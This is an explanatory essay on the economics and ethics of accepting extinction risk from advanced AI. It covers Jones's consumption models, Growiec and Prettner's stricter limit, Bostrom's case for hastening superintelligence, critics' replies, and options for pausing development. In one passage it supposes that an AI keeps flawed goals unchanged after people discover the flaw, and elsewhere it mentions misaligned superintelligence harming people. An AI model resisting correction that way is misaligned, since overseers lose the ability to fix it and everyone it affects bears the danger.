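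Longer lives have a much larger effect because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. In this example, AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If people also discount the future by 1% a year, their remaining life is worth 50 years (1/0.02) without AI and 67 years (1/0.015) with it. They could accept a 25% chance of losing all 67 and still have 50 on average. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29%.

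A cautious person who shares Amodei's medical hopes therefore has a much better reason to gamble than one who only wants to be rich. But the gamble is worth this much only if the medical advances require the dangerous kind of AI. Narrower systems such as AlphaFold might produce some of them at far less risk.

### When refusing AI means decline

Jones compares a world with AI to one that keeps getting richer without it. The following figures come from adapting his model to a world in decline, which he did not do. Suppose that without AI, consumption per person would halve permanently, and that AI would only keep it at today's level.

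With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 6 − ln 2, or 5.31, at half that level. Using AI to avoid that fall is then worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 1 − 5.31/6, or about 12%. With γ = 2, the value of a year would fall from 6 to 7 − 2, or 5, so the limit is 1 − 5/6, or about 17%.

| With AI | Without AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles | Stays at today's level | 10% | 8% | 6% |
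| Consumption becomes infinite | Stays at today's level | Anything below 100% | 14% | 8% |
| Stays at today's level | Falls by a fifth | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Stays at today's level | Halves | 12% | 17% | 25% |

The more cautious people are about gains, the more risk they will accept to avoid losses. A high γ means that extra dollars matter little to the rich and a great deal to the poor, so becoming poorer hurts more than becoming richer helps. Someone with γ = 2 would even take a bigger risk to avoid having their consumption halved than to make it infinite. So if Musk is right that only AI can prevent ruin, risk aversion is no argument against AI.

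But few of the declines considered so far would halve anyone's consumption, and in the Empty Planet scenario people even keep getting richer. The next table shows the second model's results for several such paths, again assuming that AI brings 10% growth and doesn't change death rates. It counts only consumption per person, not population size.

| Consumption per person without AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
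|---|---|---|
| Grows by 2% a year | 36% | 5% |
| Empty Planet: grows by 1% at first, levels off at 2.7 times today's | 42% | 8% |
| Stays at today's level | 45% | 12% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 50% | 27% |

For someone with γ = 2, the prospect of an Empty Planet raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 5% to 8%, and the prospect of permanent stagnation raises it to 12%. Only a long fall in living standards would justify a risk above 20%.

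A collapse could cause such a fall, but it may never happen. If refusing AI brought only a 10% chance that consumption would halve, the limit for someone with γ = 2 would drop from 17% to 1.7%. A 10% chance of a collapse that destroyed four-fifths of consumption would justify a risk of about 7%. Both figures would be lower if the collapse were decades away, or if AI might fail to prevent it.

The formula is unreliable for very deep collapses. With γ = 2, it implies that life is worse than death once consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they clearly want to go on living.

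Estimates of the danger from AI span the same range as these limits. The median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey is about the most a person with γ = 2 would accept in a growing world, and slightly less than they would accept on an Empty Planet. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is well below every limit in the table. Some specialists put the danger at about 20%, which a person with γ = 2 would accept only if living standards would otherwise fall for generations.

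### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They set γ at 1.5, discount the future by 3% a year, and assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. The highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting is then 0.28%. With log utility, it is 45%.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear only after AI has taken over. An AI could start with good goals and keep them unchanged after people discovered a flaw in them, or its rapid growth could have side effects that build up unnoticed. They find that AI would still be worth having if extinction were certain on a known date, as long as that date was at least 196 years after AI took over. If the annual risk of extinction instead kept rising as people got richer, AI would never be worth having at γ = 1.5.

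Most of the difference between 0.28% and the limits above comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to bare subsistence, and their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption instead of 6. For an average American that would be $17 million, and hardly anyone behaves as if a year of their life were worth that much. Valuing a year of life at 6 years of consumption, while keeping their other assumptions, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Their strict limit therefore deserves little weight, although their point about delayed danger stands.

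They also calculate that, even with log utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to make AI safe and so remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption in their example grows by 30% a year, this would set people back by only about seven years.

More ordinary assumptions also support spending a lot on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, as American agencies commonly do. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his main example, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even counting only people alive now.

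That result depends on guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different guesses. The right amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending would not have reduced it.

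### Why rich and poor would choose differently

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so people at different incomes should accept different risks. The next table uses the rule from the first model to show the highest annual risk of extinction at which each person would want AI to start, if it made their consumption grow by 10% a year.

| Person's yearly consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
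|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.2% | 13% |
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4% |
| $40,000 (American average) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| $400,000 | 1.2% | 0.14% |

At an annual extinction risk of 2%, an average American would refuse to run the AI. Someone with γ = 2 who consumed half as much would run it for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. They differ because, as Jones explains in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an extra thousand dollars is worth far more to a poor person than to a rich one. People in poor countries might therefore be more willing than Americans to gamble on AI.

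This assumes that AI would make poor people richer at the same rate as everyone else. They may instead expect it to take their jobs and enrich its owners. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that cannot buy the most valuable shares in AI companies, such as founders' stakes. If these households are afraid enough of losing income, they would rather stop AI, even if that permanently lowered their consumption. If they could buy those shares, they would be protected against that loss and have much less reason to object. Whether poor people would welcome the gamble therefore depends on who would own AI.

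The behaviour of AI's builders is also hard to reconcile with the table. Someone who consumed $40 million a year and had γ = 2 would accept an annual risk of about 0.001%, yet some of the richest people in the world, including Musk, are building AI that they consider dangerous. SIEPR reports that in 2015, shortly before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

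Such people may be less averse to risk than most. They may also care more about fame or discovery than about their own consumption, or believe that somebody else will build the technology if they don't. Jones told Gilson that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one keeps racing because slowing down alone would not make the world much safer.

### Objections

The model bases the value of a life on the prices people put on small risks to themselves, for example when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. Their children and country would survive their deaths but not extinction, which the model counts only as many separate deaths. Jones admits that his method treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that many people think the two are different. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone, the limit for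 avoiding a halving of consumption falls from 17% to 8% at γ = 2. Counting future generations can raise or lower the limits.

Consumption is also a narrow measure of what people could gain or lose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. In these models, people who lost all influence over their government but could buy twice as much would be better off, and the disappearance of the Korean language would not count as a loss if its last speakers were rich.

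*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by contrast, criticises work of this kind for assuming that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. If some such systems would leave people alone, the risk of extinction is lower than the chance that developers get the goals wrong, and more AI projects would fall within the limits.

The adaptation to decline also has a weakness, because it allows only two options, AI or the full decline. Suppose that more immigration, better research funding and later retirement could prevent half of the loss, so that consumption fell by a quarter instead of a half. The limit for someone with γ = 2 would then drop from 17% to about 6%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that extends Jones's first model, finds a similar effect when ordinary growth of 2% a year continues after people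 switch the AI off. In one case, the best time to run it falls from 37 years to 15. Anyone who cites decline to justify a large risk therefore has to show that nothing safer would work, which Musk and Andreessen assert but have not shown.

Finally, the models assume a benevolent planner who decides for everybody, but no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect a few politicians and company heads to make the choice, and think these people's public behaviour suggests unusually little fear of existential risk. Competition makes this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two rival developers with a planner who cares about both. The planner counts both developers' losses from a catastrophe, while each rival counts only its own, so the planner waits for a larger prize before launching. Most of the people at risk are not developers, so neither rival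 counts their losses.

Even a fair vote could impose a risk of extinction on people who rejected it. A patient can choose a dangerous operation without endangering anyone else, but a risk of extinction falls on everyone. If most people had log utility and accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction, those who would accept only 4% would have to run the same risk.

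## Should advanced AI be hastened or delayed, and whose lives count?

In Jones's model, longer lives justified a far bigger gamble on AI than greater wealth did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom centres his argument on longer life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition, mostly ageing, that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day from ageing and other causes.

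Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in the paper, counting only people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who might live later and usually favours much more patience.

### The 97% threshold

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence works as intended, he expects medicine to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

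(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. For the general version, let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates without and with superintelligence, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. The launch is then worthwhile if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If life were also twice as good afterwards, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence left ageing largely unchanged and raised remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

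Civilisational decline would make refusing AI less attractive, for example, if decline shortened people's remaining lives from 40 years to 30. A drop that large would take something like a collapse of health care.

| Remaining life with superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk, 40 years without it | Highest acceptable risk, 30 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98% |
| 60 years | 33% | 50% |

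If AI can cure ageing, even a severe decline barely changes the answer, and Bostrom's argument would be almost as strong in a thriving civilisation. Decline matters much more if AI can't cure ageing. A 25% fall in quality of life would then have the same effect as losing the ten years, because the formula depends only on quality multiplied by length.

The 97% limit assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the limit drops to 44%, and the ten-year loss would raise it to 52%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He models this reluctance with estimates from health economics, but on those estimates alone the limit is still about 93%. The estimates come from studies of lives of ordinary length, which are a weak basis for judging how people would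 value 1,400 years.

### How long to wait for safer AI

A patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate, r, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and this level is 19%. A starting risk of 50% falls to that level in 9.4 years. The table shows the best delays for that starting risk, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column adds one assumption to those of the column before.

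| Risk falls each year by | All years of life count equally | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good afterwards | Aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No delay | Never launch | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | 29.1 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly and often pointless if it improves very slowly. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay under the first column's assumptions is only eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, launching at once is best unless safety improves very quickly.

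Decline would shorten these delays somewhat. With 30 years of remaining life instead of 40, the 9.4 years become 7.2.

Bostrom makes a more important assumption when he converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old, so during a delay of a few years, less than a third as many people would die as the model implies.

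With realistic death rates, which would rise to about 1% as today's population aged, the 9.4-year delay becomes roughly 17 years and the eight-month delay becomes about ten years. Bostrom's case for AI over no AI still holds, because it depends on total remaining life, but his case for haste becomes much weaker.

### The old and the young

A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. She loses almost nothing by waiting a year, so on life expectancy alone she has no reason to accept a risk of extinction this year if AI will be safer next year. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within a year. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that he should want AI launched once the risk is down to 32%.

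Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier. He thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since many old people care about their grandchildren and young people care about their parents and grandparents.

Falling births may therefore affect AI policy by making the electorate older. As a country ages, more of its citizens have a personal interest in a fast launch. Young people, who have the most to lose from a bad launch, become a smaller share of voters, and children can't vote.

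### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built an AGI but before they deploy it widely, because they could then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then research cuts the risk by 5% a year. Once AGI exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% a year for the following five years.

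These rates would cut the risk by almost half in the first 16 months, and by less than a quarter in the five years after that. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause after building AGI is therefore about 16 months. If it is 20%, the best pause is about nine months.

If developers could also build AGI sooner, doing so would be better under the model, because the period of fastest safety progress would start sooner. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then be prepared to slow down during scale-up and deployment.

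Following the advice to rush but not the advice to pause is dangerous. Suppose the risk is 20% and developers could have AGI immediately. If they rushed to build it and then paused for 16 months, the risk at launch would be about 10%. If they rushed and didn't pause, the risk would still be 20%, compared with 15% if they had taken the full five years and launched without a pause.

All this depends on a burst of safety progress that no one has measured. Developers would also have to recognise when they had reached AGI and trust that the system was safe to study. They might then be under more pressure to launch than ever before, with an enormously valuable product to sell and rivals close behind.

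Tests could help developers decide when to stop waiting. Bostrom adds tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail, and lets developers respond to the results. In the five-year scenario, when developers start with no idea how dangerous their system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests he assumes are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

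### When future generations count

Bostrom himself made the best-known case for patience in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity could settle other galaxies, every year of delay would mean an immense number of lives never lived. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of it, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of about that length.

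By this standard, the 300-year innovation pause that Hanson fears would itself mean losing only about 0.00003% of the future. On the impersonal view, decline matters mainly if it makes a permanent loss more likely.

How long to wait then depends on the other dangers humanity faces. Bostrom summarises a rule Damon Binder proposed in 2021, that humanity should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and a year's research would lower it to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. If the chance of some other existential catastrophe that year is 0.1%, waiting is clearly worthwhile.

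Let h be the background hazard and r the yearly rate at which safety research cuts the risk from AI. The gain from waiting exceeds the danger until the risk from AI falls to h ÷ (h + r). The next table assumes that r is 10%.

| Background hazard per year | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait if AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

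Binder's formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, and it also gives a launch at 19% if the hazard is set to Bostrom's individual death rate of 2.5%. Their answers differ so much largely because Bostrom counts every death during the wait as a loss of the same kind, while Binder counts only events that would end humanity's future.

Most forms of decline would add little to the hazard in Binder's formula. A smaller or poorer population still has a future, and survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild. If the risk of collapse were 0.1% a year and one collapse in ten were permanent, collapse would add only 0.01% a year to the hazard.

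A decline that made a world war more likely could add more to the background hazard. If it doubled the hazard from 0.1% to 0.2%, the best wait would fall from 29 years to about 23. But decline could also mean fewer safety researchers, and if that slowed their progress from 10% a year to 5%, the best wait would rise to 46 years. Decline is therefore not automatically a reason to hurry, even for someone who cares about the distant future.

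*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* makes a similar comparison. Delay lowers the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else, and raises it if other technologies, such as synthetic biology, are the greater threat. The risk from AI might also change for reasons other than safety research. War could increase it, and so could a stock of powerful chips that developers could suddenly put to use. People with enhanced intelligence might handle AI better.

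### Is the future really so valuable?

The billion-year calculation assumes that humanity would survive for most of that time if it got past the present danger. According to the forum post *Summary*, David Thorstad objects that a high risk of extinction also makes humanity less likely to reach later centuries. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a large gain but not an astronomical one.

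The gain is astronomical only if risk falls to a very low level and stays there, as the time-of-perils argument assumes. Superintelligence might make this happen, but that is an additional assumption, and people who want to delay AI for the sake of the distant future need it as much as those who want to hasten AI.

Toby Ord has raised a related problem for people who want faster progress. Reaching every future stage a year sooner would give humanity an extra year at the most advanced stage if something outside its control, such as the Sun, fixes the date of its end. But if progress itself causes the end, that would also come a year sooner, and humanity would lose a year. Nobody knows which of these is the case.

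### The critics and Bostrom's replies

Haggstrom, who had already objected to taking such a gamble without most people's consent, accuses Bostrom of arguing strongly for moving fast while leaving himself an easy defence. If anyone calls the argument reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom also thinks the calculation misrepresents what people want. He suspects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000.

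Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, also argued that existing people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, so a calculation that counts only their own years of life leaves out much of what matters to them. One commenter called the person-affecting view sociopathic. Others replied that many people hold it sincerely, because they think helping those who exist matters more than creating new people.

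Bostrom replied that he thinks the view deserves some weight alongside others, but that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He said that working out the implications of one view at a time is normal in philosophy. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

He is right about governments, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. One commenter proposed testing how much a modest concern for them would change the results. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4 in the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The risk at launch would then be 6% instead of 19%. Bostrom's advice to hurry therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight.

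Another commenter pointed out that the first formula gives the same answer if superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bostrom replied that the formula only shows when average life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people differs from letting technology advance. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the formula doesn't show that a 97% risk is worth taking.

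The models also leave out fates worse than death. If a few people used superintelligence to rule everyone else forever, their subjects might live for 1,400 years in misery, and the formulas would count that as a success unless q₁ were lowered to allow for it.

Several commenters asked why only superintelligence should be able to extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it better to wait. In his five-year scenario with a 50% risk, if medicine brought death rates down to the hoped-for level as soon as AGI existed, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Money spent on the biology of ageing, or on narrow medical AI, would therefore help people alive today and make it easier to wait for superintelligence.

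### Who could pause?

A well-timed pause might be good in theory, but Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. Research might move to less careful companies or secret military programmes. Chips might keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may be less willing to stop when it matters. And a ban meant to be temporary might become permanent, or require worldwide surveillance to enforce. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than to reject one.

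He prefers that a leading company pause until it has used up its own lead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the present lead at a few months, less than the 16-month pause in his scenario. A government could impose a longer pause, and an international agreement could reach further still, but both would be harder to end. He also suggests a more limited arrangement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

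The argument became practical in 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work and Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. Earlier that year, Haggstrom had feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to rush. He had criticised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for insisting on continued progress and for ending with the words "We have no time to lose." Amodei's later call for a slowdown suggests Haggstrom was too pessimistic about him, although it is easier to call for a slower industry than to slow down alone.

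Without President Trump's support, the American government is unlikely to impose a moratorium or join a treaty that requires one. Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but any that refused would gain on the others, and competition law may limit what rivals can promise each other.

How many lives a pause saves depends on how much the risk from AI falls during it. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Launching it now would kill 1.65 billion people on average. If a one-year pause lowered the risk to 18%, the launch would kill about 1.47 billion on average and 62 million would die of ordinary causes during the wait, which is still over 100 million fewer deaths than with an immediate launch. If the pause lowered the risk only to 19.8%, there would be about 30 million more deaths than with an immediate launch.

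A person who counts only people alive today should therefore support that pause if it cuts the risk by more than about 3% of its present level. Someone who cares above all about humanity's survival, and thinks other dangers carry a 0.1% risk a year, should support it if it cuts the risk by more than 0.4%. A pause that leaves the same systems idle for a year might not meet either threshold, but one that gives researchers time and computing power to study them could easily meet both.
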